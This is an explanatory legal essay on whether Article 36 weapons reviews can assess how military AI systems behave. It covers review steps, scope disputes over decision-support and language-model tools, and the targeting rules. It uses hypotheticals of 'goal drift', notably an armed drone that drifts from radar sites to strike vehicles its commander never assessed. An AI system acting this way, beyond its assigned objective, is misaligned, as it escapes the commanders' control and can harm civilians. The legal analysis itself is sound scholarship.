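# Can State Weapons Reviews Assess the Behavioral Dispositions of AI Systems?

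## What is a legal review of a new weapon?

A legal review of a new weapon, or weapons review, is a state's own check of whether it could lawfully use a weapon or way of fighting that it is considering adopting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to carry out these reviews. Reviewers apply international law, above all international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how states and armed groups may fight. Most states with a review body place it under their defense ministry, and it works largely in peacetime, before anyone has used the weapon in combat.

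These reviews were developed around weapons whose effects follow from their design. An engineer can fire a shell on a range, measure how far the fragments fly, and give the reviewer a figure that holds for other shells of the same make. The developers of a trained AI model do not specify its response to each situation, so its tendencies have to be inferred by running it many times and observing a sample of its behavior. Even a good sample can be misleading. The international lawyer Russell Buchan, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), points out that a weapon's excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement" if there is no technical explanation for it.

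*Learned behavior* is behavior that results from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, a drone's camera software can learn to identify tanks from thousands of labeled photographs. A *behavioral disposition* is a system's tendency to act in a certain way across a class of situations, which observers infer from its behavior. The same software might tend to label any tracked vehicle a tank, including bulldozers. A *refusal tendency* is a disposition to decline certain instructions or stop a task, as when a language model that helps staff officers plan strikes will not list targets near a hospital. *Goal drift* is a gradual departure from the assigned objective while the system is running. An example would be a surveillance drone that is ordered to watch a bridge but, over several hours, shifts to following the trucks that cross it.

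The treaty uses none of these terms. Buchan instead discusses "black box" systems, whose developers cannot always explain what the systems do, and "emergent behaviour", which he attributes to systems that keep learning after they enter service.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36, a single sentence, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds that party, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't define its key terms or prescribe a procedure. Much of what reviewers now assume comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes IHL. The ICRC published a commentary on the Protocol in 1987 and then the standard reference on reviews, *A Guide to the Legal Review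 of New Weapons* (2006).

Because of the words "in some or all circumstances", a review can have outcomes between full approval and rejection. If every use of a weapon would be unlawful, as with poison, the state must not adopt it. If only certain uses would be unlawful, the reviewer can demand design changes or approve the weapon with restrictions, which then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which should be approved only with conditions because forces could hardly use it lawfully against a few military targets in the middle of a civilian population. Buchan applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed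 on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer need not reject the vehicle but must tell commanders in which conditions it is accurate.

The other standard phrase, "normal or expected use", comes from the ICRC's commentary, not the treaty. A state has to assess a weapon in its intended use but does not have to analyze every possible misuse. A soldier can turn almost any weapon on civilians, and doing so does not make the weapon itself unlawful. But expected use covers more than the designer's intention. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider how the armed forces plan to use the weapon, including their doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. A missile designed for use against ships at sea needs a different assessment if the buyer plans to fire it into ports.

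The duty also starts early. Buchan argues that a light review is enough at the exploratory stage and that a more intensive one should follow once development begins. The ICRC recommends reviews at the design stage, during prototype testing, and in any case before the state signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot simply rely on the seller's assurances or another government's conclusion.

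### The steps of a review

Reviewers traditionally ask whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, whether a specific rule bans it, whether it falls under the general prohibitions, and whether national policy adds limits.

The ICRC reads the treaty's wording broadly, to cover all types of weapons, lethal or not, and the ways forces use them. A rifle is clearly covered, but it is harder to decide whether software that only advises a human is.

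Next the reviewer checks whether the weapon is banned by a treaty that binds the state or by a customary rule, which binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. Banned weapons include poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers built to blind people. The result can differ between states. Anti-personnel landmines fail this step in a country that has joined the 1997 convention against them and may pass, under restrictions, in one that has not. AI rarely makes a difference at this step. An autonomous drone that sprayed nerve gas, for example, would be unlawful because of the gas. The ICRC observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that IHL does not explicitly refer to autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action.

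With no specific ban in the way, the reviewer turns to the prohibitions that apply to all weapons. One rules out weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and another those that would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The prohibition that matters most for learned behavior is the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon falls under it if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC breaks this down into parts that a reviewer could examine one by one:

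- whether the "target profile", the generalized description such as a shape or radar signature that triggers a strike, fits only lawful targets;
- how accurately the sensors detect what the profile calls for;
- how reliably the software turns that information into a decision to fire;
- how accurately the weapon then hits what it has selected.

A weapon that passes this test can still be used in an unlawful attack, because IHL also has targeting rules that apply to each attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Compliance depends heavily on context. Buchan describes a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because she has heard rustling. She probably commits an indiscriminate attack, but probably does not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence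 reports have warned of an attack from that woodland. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The judgment is made beforehand, based on what the attacker could foresee, and there is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. *Precautions* are the practical steps that attackers must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing that will do the least harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

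Commanders normally apply the targeting rules, since they know the situation on the ground. But the ICRC considers these rules relevant to a review "to the extent that" the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects show whether forces will be able to use it lawfully in foreseeable situations. This is fairly simple to assess for a shell, because a person chooses the target, but much harder when the weapon's software selects targets.

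Whether national policy belongs in the sequence is less settled. Buchan's list of steps stops at the general rules, and he argues that Article 36 calls only for a legal assessment, not an ethical, economic or policy one. States that also consider policy do so by choice. The ICRC reports that some states let reviewers consider how the law is likely to develop, to avoid paying for a weapon that a treaty may soon restrict. Buchan classes this as policy too. It is relevant to AI because governments are discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

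In the ICRC's sequence, the last step is instead to consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience if no existing rule covers the weapon. Lawyers call this standard the Martens clause. Buchan accepts that the clause would strongly constrain weapons that target people autonomously if it were binding in its own right, but he does not think state practice supports that reading. He treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

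### The evidence listed in the 2006 guide

The ICRC's guide has one part on substance, which covers the weapons to be reviewed and the rules that apply to them, and one on procedure. On procedure, the ICRC recommends an archive of past decisions and a standing review body with access to military, medical, technical and environmental experts and the power to order tests. It says that buying a weapon without that body's approval would be hard to justify. States need not publish their findings, but parties to the Protocol must share their procedures with one another.

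Section 1.3, on empirical data, bears most directly on learned behavior because it lists what the ICRC thinks a reviewer should know about a weapon before judging it. The list begins with a full technical description, including the intended targets and how the weapon destroys or injures. It then covers technical performance: the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism (for example, failure rates and the sensitivity of unexploded ordnance), the area the weapon covers, and whether users can confine its foreseeable effects to the target or control them in time and space.

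The ICRC's health questions are more detailed. They cover the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate, and any disability or disfigurement specific to the weapon's design. For weapons that injure by some means other than explosion or projectiles, the ICRC also asks whether researchers have gathered all the relevant scientific evidence, whether victims would suffer permanent psychological or physical change, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat them. The reviewer should also find out whether there are adequate studies of the weapon's effects on the environment, how long the damage would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and how it would affect civilians.

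Section 1.3 of the ICRC guide does not address software that learns, which is unsurprising in a text from January 2006. It includes no questions about training data, performance in untested conditions, changes in behavior after approval, or how a system responds to instructions it tends to decline. However, the heading "accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism" is broad enough to cover an image classifier's error rate, so a reviewer could demand that figure under the existing guide.

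An error rate measured in testing is a less reliable guide to later performance for an AI classifier than for a bomb fuse. A fuse that fails in two of a hundred test drops will fail at about that rate in the next hundred if the conditions are similar, but a classifier that errs on two of a hundred test images may do far worse on a winter landscape if its training images all came from a desert. Buchan lists incomplete, synthetic or biased training data among the reasons such systems can act unpredictably in new surroundings. The guide addresses this problem only by advising states to review a weapon again when new evidence emerges about how it performs in operation.

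The ICRC has intended to update its 2006 guide for a decade. In October 2016 it wrote in *Legal review of new weapons*, a report on an expert round table, that it was updating the guide in consultation with states. According to *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), a commentary in The Strategist, an Australian policy site, the new edition was on its way, and the ICRC had brought together representatives of 13 countries in late 2018 to discuss reviews. Yet in *Weapons and international humanitarian law*, published in September 2024, the ICRC still described a decision "to embark on a project to update the guide", in order to reflect current state practice and identify the difficulties of reviewing new technologies. It does not appear to have published a new edition since, and Buchan, writing in 2026, still uses the 2006 text.

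The nearest substitute is the ICRC's 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, which briefly discusses reviews. In it, the ICRC holds that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon works in its normal or expected use, and that a state must review the weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. This is a position paper from an organization campaigning for a new treaty, and it does not cover decision-support software. It has no counterpart to section 1.3, so a reviewer who accepts the ICRC's standard still has no checklist of the evidence needed to meet it.

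### How many states carry out reviews

Few states are known to conduct reviews. When the ICRC published its guide in 2006, nine had confirmed having a national review mechanism: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten years later, when 174 states had ratified the Protocol, Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, put the number at between 15 and 20. He said many of the others relied on information from manufacturers and on reviews by other states, which the ICRC tells buyers not to do. In 2019, The Strategist put the number at fewer than 20, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia–Pacific region. Buchan repeated that figure in 2026.

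A slightly higher count comes from the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, a book with sources up to 2021. She arrives at "at least twenty" by adding to the ICRC's nine:

- Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, where she interviewed the reviewing authorities herself;
- Argentina, Denmark and Mexico, which had indicated in talks on unexploded munitions that they respect Article 36;
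- Finland, Italy and Russia, which asserted in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that they comply;
- Israel, which described its approach in public for the first time in 2016.

The evidence for these twenty countries varies in strength. A published regulation, such as the one Denmark released in 2018, shows that a procedure exists, which is stronger evidence than a diplomat's statement that a country complies. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, so the count covers 18 of 174 parties, or about one in ten. Other governments may run reviews without telling anyone, since governments tend to keep the subject secret, but Jevglevskaja doubts that many do. She remarks that delegates at the UN talks praise Article 36 so constantly that a newcomer could easily believe most of the governments in the room conduct reviews conscientiously.

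### Does the duty bind states outside the Protocol?

Jevglevskaja counted 22 states that had not joined the Protocol, including India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. Article 36 binds them only if it has also become customary law. To decide whether it has, lawyers look for widespread and consistent practice by states, and a belief among those states that the law requires that practice.

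The argument that the duty of review is also customary law rests on how many states have joined the treaty. International courts have sometimes accepted very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of a parallel customary rule, and the argument is stronger when successive treaties repeat the same obligation. Buchan therefore gives weight to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which he reads as containing an earlier duty of review. But in the text reproduced in the ICRC's guide, the parties only reserve the right to come to an understanding later about future improvements in armaments, which sounds more like a plan to negotiate than a duty on each state to check its own weapons.

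Buchan acknowledges two objections to the view that customary law requires weapons reviews. First, most parties do not seem to do what Article 36 requires, so the number of ratifications is weak evidence of what states do in practice. Second, the non-parties that do conduct reviews deny that they have to, and practice without a sense of legal obligation is poor evidence of a customary rule. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of Defense Department policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but notes that Article 36 does not bind it.

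The ICRC reaches the same result differently. It reasoned in 2006 that because states may not use unlawful weapons, a state that takes its obligations seriously has to find out whether a new weapon is lawful, and that this arguably applies to every state. Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. More recently, the ICRC has derived the duty from the obligation to "ensure respect" for IHL, which appears in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions and which Buchan also regards as customary law.

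Buchan agrees that this obligation requires some review, but he thinks the review is narrower than the one Article 36 requires. A non-party must review a weapon only shortly before fielding it, and only for compliance with IHL, while parties to the Protocol must begin at the study stage and consider all the international law that binds them. On his reading, a non-party could develop and train a targeting system for years without any legal review and would break the law only if it fielded the system unreviewed, whereas a party would be in breach from the study stage.

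## Which AI systems do states have to review?

Article 36 covers only a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". If software is none of these, the treaty does not oblige anyone to examine how it behaves. Suppose a program for ranking possible targets tends to rank schools too high. If the state that buys it counts it as a means of warfare, a weapons reviewer can demand its error rates and restrict its use. If the state counts it as office software, no weapons reviewer will look for the problem, though engineers may still notice it in acceptance tests, or a legal adviser may notice it when checking a particular strike.

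Klonowska (2022), a legal researcher writing on the ICRC's blog, says the treaty's drafters deliberately left the three terms undefined. They wanted to cover a wide range of military equipment and to stop states from avoiding review by giving a new tool a different name. As a result, it is unclear where the duty to review ends.

### Weapon, means and method

The term "weapon" is the easiest to apply. Buchan defines it as an instrument that can carry out an attack, and the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in ...", so an armed drone qualifies. Several states, including France, Germany and Japan, hold that attacks include some cyber operations with no physical effect, such as deleting data or stopping a network from working. On that view, software can be a weapon even if it injures nobody.

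"Means" of warfare is harder to define. The ICRC guide describes means and methods together as the tools of war and the ways in which forces use them, and lawyers long treated "means" as little more than another word for weapons. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out reviews for the British armed forces, defined a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. Buchan and Klonowska both rely on this definition. An unarmed mine-clearance vehicle is a means of warfare, for example, because it lets an army advance where it otherwise could not. Most disagreements about AI software are about whether its impact is direct enough to meet this definition.

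A "method" is the general way forces use a weapon or means. Buchan's examples include high-altitude bombing and attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones. He excludes the specific tactics soldiers use on the battlefield.

### Iron Dome and the integral-element test

A missile depends on sensors, radar and software, so a reviewer has to decide which of these count as part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland proposed a test in a 2017 paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN group in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons. As Buchan reports it, the test is whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon. For example, if a state acquires and installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, the reviewer of the missile must consider the sensor too. Buchan applies the same reasoning to any software critical to enabling an attack. In a passage that Klonowska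 quotes, the two governments wrote that what else counts as a means of warfare "is up for debate".

Buchan illustrates the test with Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system. Its software identifies incoming rockets and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit a populated area, calculates when it is safe to intercept them given the falling debris, decides to fire, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. He treats the whole system as one weapon because it goes from identifying a target to engaging it without interruption. A reviewer who followed his approach would have to examine both the interceptor's warhead and the software's behavior, including any tendency to mistake a light aircraft for a rocket.

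The Protocol's definition of attack includes violence in defense, which largely answers the possible objection that a defensive tool like Iron Dome may not need a review. That objection appears in a footnote in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. It would be stronger for an unarmed defensive system, such as a radar that only warns civilians to take shelter, because McClelland's definition of means refers to offensive capability.

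For most states, it makes little difference whether a component belongs to the weapon system. As Buchan notes, a component outside it will probably count as a means of warfare and need a review anyway. The distinction matters more in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a narrow definition can leave components unreviewed. Buchan quotes a 1979 US Army regulation under which a weapon system includes only components that directly cause injury or damage. Read literally, it would require a review of an interceptor but not of the software that determines when to launch it. The regulation is old, however, and the US now has a separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

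### Systems that recommend targets

Decision-support systems inform or recommend decisions that a person then makes. Drawing on press reports and Human Rights Watch, Buchan discusses three that Israel used in its war with Hamas from 2023. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel does similar work for buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks marked people to their homes. Analysts check the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and more senior intelligence officers make the final decision on targets. With Lavender, another group decides when, where and with what weapon to attack.

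Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help people find enemy fighters and structures, which directly affects Israel's offensive capability. He does not think it matters that a human makes the final decision. He adopts a test from researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not need one. An article in JUSTICE reaches a similar conclusion about Gospel and Fire Factory, another Israeli decision-support system, because they guide operational decisions.

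The exclusion of navigation software is hard to reconcile with McClelland's wording. A bomber that cannot navigate has no offensive capability, so navigation software affects that capability at least as directly as a list of names that several officers will check. A more convincing difference is that Lavender influences who or what is attacked, while navigation software does not. On this reading, whether a system falls within the scope of a review depends on its role in choosing targets, not on how much it adds to military strength.

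Klonowska's argument is closer to this reading. In *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, a chapter in the 2020 volume of the Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, she proposes that a state should not deploy an item without a review if it meets four criteria:

- it poses a challenge to the application of IHL;
- it is integral to military decision-making;
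- it has a significant impact on military operations;
- it contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

Her blog post for the ICRC explains how a reviewer might apply a slightly different version of the list. Software that recognizes targets in a video feed would be covered because it interprets and filters what the human sees, but a camera that only displays the feed would not. Her example is facial recognition software that tends to misidentify certain women. If commanders make it an integral part of targeting, its errors can lead to unlawful decisions even though a person makes each decision.

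She supports this with how states came to treat cyber tools. Many now review software that causes harm through a chain of effects, but not software that passively collects information. In her view, a system that turns raw data into a recommendation also does more than passively collect information. According to Buchan, she implies in her chapter that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but concludes that the important point is that they are at least methods. The term "method" would fit an army's routine use of AI to build target lists, since this is a general way of fighting.

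Neither label would trigger a review under US policy. The Department of Defense told SIPRI that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare. That reply cites a version of the acquisition directive certified in 2007, and the department's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists a newer version from September 2020. In 2026, Buchan still described US practice as covering only weapons and weapon systems, with no general review of means or methods. US lawyers can still examine a decision-support system when they advise on an operation, but under other procedures.

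### A language model bought as a service

A general-purpose language model is harder to classify than Lavender because its developer did not build it for any one military task. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A clerk who uses one of these models to draft a travel memo is not using a weapon, means or method of warfare under any interpretation of those terms.

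The same kind of model can also be used in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. It accessed Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the aircraft or other weapons available nearby, and orders the strike, all in one interface.

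On Buchan's reading, a model that processes targeting information inside such a platform is part of a means of warfare. It would probably meet Klonowska's criteria too, provided that commanders rely on its output and do not use it only to edit text. The model's civilian origin would not exempt it. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, 2025) holds that software not originally developed for military purposes should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. The integral-element test weighs against review as long as a person orders each strike, because that order breaks the continuous chain that made Iron Dome a single weapon. If engineers put the model into a drone to pick targets, it would become part of a weapon system even under the narrow US practice.

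The review therefore has to cover the model in a particular use, and that use can change without a new purchase. A staff officer with access to the office portal could paste in intelligence reports and ask which of six buildings to strike first. A review triggered by the purchase would miss this use because the state bought the model for paperwork. But Article 36 also applies to the "adoption" of a means or method. If a commander made this use standard practice, that would arguably count as adoption, and a party to the Protocol would then have to review it. It would be much harder to argue that the article covers a single improvised query.

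Buying AI as a service makes this more difficult. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), observe that armed forces obtain some AI in much the way they obtain services, with repeated changes over time, whereas the usual review follows a linear purchase of goods. A shell arrives in a crate, and the state can withhold approval until the review is complete. A hosted model may already be in use across a department when someone first proposes it for targeting, and the supplier may have updated it since the contract began. (Whether an update makes the model "new" again is a separate question.)

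### Agent Network

In June 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network. Its AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps without a prompt for each one, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the agents will also support "predictive targeting".

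If the system works as the Department describes, it is neither a weapon nor an integral element of one, and US policy on weapons reviews would not cover it. Buchan's reading would cover it, because the Department lists targeting among the system's purposes. Klonowska's criteria probably would too, because the agents decide which findings to bring to a commander's attention and how to turn them into options, which is the kind of filtering she has in mind. An agent that only tracked spare parts would fall outside both readings, so a reviewer might need to consider the network's agents separately, according to their functions.

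The United States has not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it by treaty, however broadly the article is read. But Buchan thinks non-parties have a narrower duty, and that duty covers means and methods as well as weapons. If he is right, the Department must check before fielding Agent Network whether forces can use it in compliance with IHL.

The Department does not appear to have said publicly whether it has reviewed Agent Network as a weapon, plans to, or considers a review unnecessary. In its announcement, it promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and makes a general commitment that the system will uphold US legal and ethical obligations, but it does not mention a weapons review. Lawyers may be examining the system under another procedure or in secret.

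### The case for a narrow scope and for a wide one

One argument for a narrow scope is that it limits reviewers' workload. Armed forces use AI for maintenance, logistics, intelligence and electronic warfare, and Goussac and Liivoja point out that militaries have used software for decades without significant concerns about its legality. SIPRI's test, taken literally, could cover a translation program if an analyst used it on an intercepted message that later went into a target file. Only about twenty states are known to review their weapons at all, and a review body that had to assess every such program would have less time to review weapons such as missiles.

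The other argument is that people decide whether to act on the recommendation. A list of buildings doesn't violate IHL until someone acts on it, and the commander who does must apply the targeting rules, often with a lawyer's advice. JUSTICE reports that Israel's military puts AI-selected targets through processes meant to ensure meaningful human involvement before any attack. If those checks work, they should stop a bad recommendation from leading to an attack.

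Supporters of a wide scope doubt that the checks work so reliably. Klonowska cites automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and the loss of skill among people who stop doing a task themselves. Speed adds to the problem. Stanley (2026), the Department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He did not say how many of these targets the software had proposed, but at that pace any check has to be quick. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026).

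A commander also cannot correct for what the software leaves out. If an agent fails to retrieve a report that families have moved into a warehouse, the officer who approves the strike sees an ordinary warehouse. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that human oversight cannot be assumed "from the mere presence of an operator". Their paper identifies this problem without measuring it, so it supports testing how well officers catch errors but does not show that they usually miss them.

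The case for wide review is stronger for software that proposes or ranks targets. The argument that human control makes review unnecessary assumes that people will notice the system's mistakes in time, and a state that exempts the system on this ground may never test that assumption. Reviewers' workload is a good reason to exclude translation programs and spare-parts software, and Klonowska's criteria would mostly exclude them. Goussac and Liivoja favor a functional approach, developed by the lawyer Damian Copeland, in which the state asks whether international law regulates what the software does and spends less effort on whether it is a "means". A state could approve a general-purpose model for one defined targeting use and bar other targeting uses until a reviewer has examined them. The staff officer with six buildings to rank would then have to use an approved tool or rank them without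 one.

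## Does the law require reviewers to examine how a system tends to behave?

Additional Protocol I does not mention behavioral dispositions, so any duty to examine them must follow from rules that diplomats wrote in the 1970s with human soldiers and conventional weapons in mind. Lawyers agree that a reviewer must reject a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, but they disagree about whether the reviewer must also apply the targeting rules, which govern each attack, to software that selects targets.

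### The traditional view

On the traditional view, a reviewer determines whether forces could ever use a weapon lawfully, and commanders are responsible for each actual use. Reviewers who follow this view do not normally consider distinction, proportionality or precautions. Colonel Damian Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional view in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) and argues that it is not enough for autonomous weapons.

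US practice is similar. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers McKee and Colclough explain that American reviews focus on whether the weapon's design would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the lawyers also assess how the forces plan to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

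One reason for this division of labor is that commanders know the circumstances of a particular attack. Reviewers work years earlier, without that information, so they cannot judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

Another reason comes from the wording of the law. Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), argues that distinction mainly regulates attacks, not weapons. He imagines an enemy command center in a city, with five to ten civilians in the building, where proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whose uniforms it recognizes reliably, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone because she directs it at a military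 objective. He thinks choosing the bomb would be illegal, because it would kill more civilians.

This argument works only if the commander knows that the drone can mistake mops and telephones for rifles. Wood says she does know, and that she can predict what the drone will do. But someone must have tested the drone to learn this, and without the results she could not have estimated three to five deaths or compared the drone with the bomb. The example supports the view that a known tendency to make mistakes does not by itself make a weapon unlawful, but it does not support approving the drone without finding out what it mistakes for a rifle.

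### The case for including the targeting rules

Copeland replies that a reviewer must analyze whether a system designed to perform targeting functions can do so in compliance with the targeting rules, because an autonomous weapon does part of the work of distinguishing combatants from civilians after the last human decision. With a rifle, the soldier makes that distinction, so a reviewer can assess the weapon alone. Copeland's proposed "functional review" would cover only the functions that the targeting rules regulate.

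Copeland has developed his position on legal reviews over several works. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Sanders and Copeland wrote that reviews should restrict such weapons where they cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with IHL. The two then wrote *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022) with Rain Liivoja. In his thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland calls the traditional review process "insufficient" because it does not consider in detail the rules on the use of force.

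The text of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I supports including the targeting rules in a weapons review. It requires states to check a weapon against "this Protocol", which contains those rules, and nothing in the article exempts them. The ICRC also wrote in its 2006 guide that reviewers cannot assess a means of warfare "in isolation from its expected method of use".

Reviewers need evidence of how the software behaves even if machines have no legal duties. The ICRC insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for it, and Wood argues that an autonomous weapon cannot attack in the legal sense, because it only executes a process that a person started. If so, it makes little sense to ask, as Copeland does, whether software complies with distinction. Reviewers can instead ask whether a commander who activates the system in the expected way can comply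 with distinction. The answer still depends on the software's behavior, because the commander relies on it to choose the individual targets.

A more serious objection is that a reviewer cannot apply context-dependent rules in advance. Buchan accepts that commanders are usually best placed to judge compliance, but says reviewers must closely examine whether a weapon makes compliance harder and, if it does, attach conditions. He applies this to Where's Daddy?, the Israeli software that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. In his view, the reviewer must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. The reviewer must also tell them to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition, but does not decide whether any particular strike is proportionate.

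Buchan's version is more convincing for proportionality, because a reviewer can identify a recurring risk without knowing the target. For distinction, Copeland's demand for specific evidence is hard to avoid, because the state has given the software the task of recognizing targets. Neither argument shows that the law requires a separate functional step, and Copeland writes only that states "may adopt" one. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, is less confident in existing law. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* argues that reviewers will evaluate new weapons effectively only if states accept a new legal obligation to ensure human control.

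### Directing the weapon: Article 51(4)(b)

Article 51(4)(b) of the Protocol counts an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Customary law applies the same test to weapons themselves. The relevant disposition is learned target recognition, the system's tendency to treat certain shapes, signals or movements as targets.

The word "cannot" suggests a high bar. A weapon that occasionally hits the wrong vehicle is not one that its users cannot direct. How many mistakes the law tolerates depends partly on what counts as the attack, and here the ICRC and Wood disagree:

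- The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Every possible strike must therefore be lawful. If a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, she commits an indiscriminate attack.
- Wood treats the commander's decision to send the weapon against an objective as the attack, and counts expected mistakes as incidental harm. He thinks an anti-tank weapon that might strike civilian construction vehicles could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armor is important enough and no more discriminate weapon is available.

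One objection to Wood's reading is that the bomb kills a cleaner because he is inside the target, while the drone aims at the cleaner himself. Wood replies that the commander intends to attack only the command center in both cases. The ICRC acknowledges disagreement about what constitutes an attack, so two reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same test results. Both would need to know which civilian objects the system confuses with targets.

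They could also differ over how many of the weapon's expected uses must be lawful. On the traditional view, a drone that recognizes tanks well in the desert but badly in towns would pass, because it has a lawful use. According to the ICRC, forces must be able to use a weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. By that standard, the drone would fail if the state planned to use it in towns, unless the state limited it to the desert.

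Recognition also matters for people whose status changes during an attack. Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or whose wounds leave them defenseless. The ICRC warns that a sensor might not distinguish a soldier who is laying down a rifle from one who is about to raise it. Wood replies that soldiers have to make their surrender clear, and that some existing systems already recognize raised hands and discarded weapons. A reviewer can test whether a particular system recognizes these signs, but success with standard gestures would not fully answer the ICRC's concern that a gesture's meaning depends on its context.

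### Limiting the effects: Article 51(4)(c)

Point (c) covers means of combat whose effects users cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The ICRC includes effects that users cannot control in time or space. This makes goal drift and any change in behavior after activation relevant.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy radar sites on a ridge, and after an hour it begins to attack vehicles in the next valley. It may now strike people and objects whose legal status she never considered. If it moves on to ammunition trucks on the same empty ridge, its targets are still military objectives, and the goal drift may be only a military failure. If civilians were nearby, however, attacking the trucks could be unlawful, because civilian harm that is proportionate for destroying a radar may be excessive for destroying one truck. Goal drift becomes a legal problem when it leads to strikes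 that the commander did not assess, or could not lawfully have approved, before she activated the weapon.

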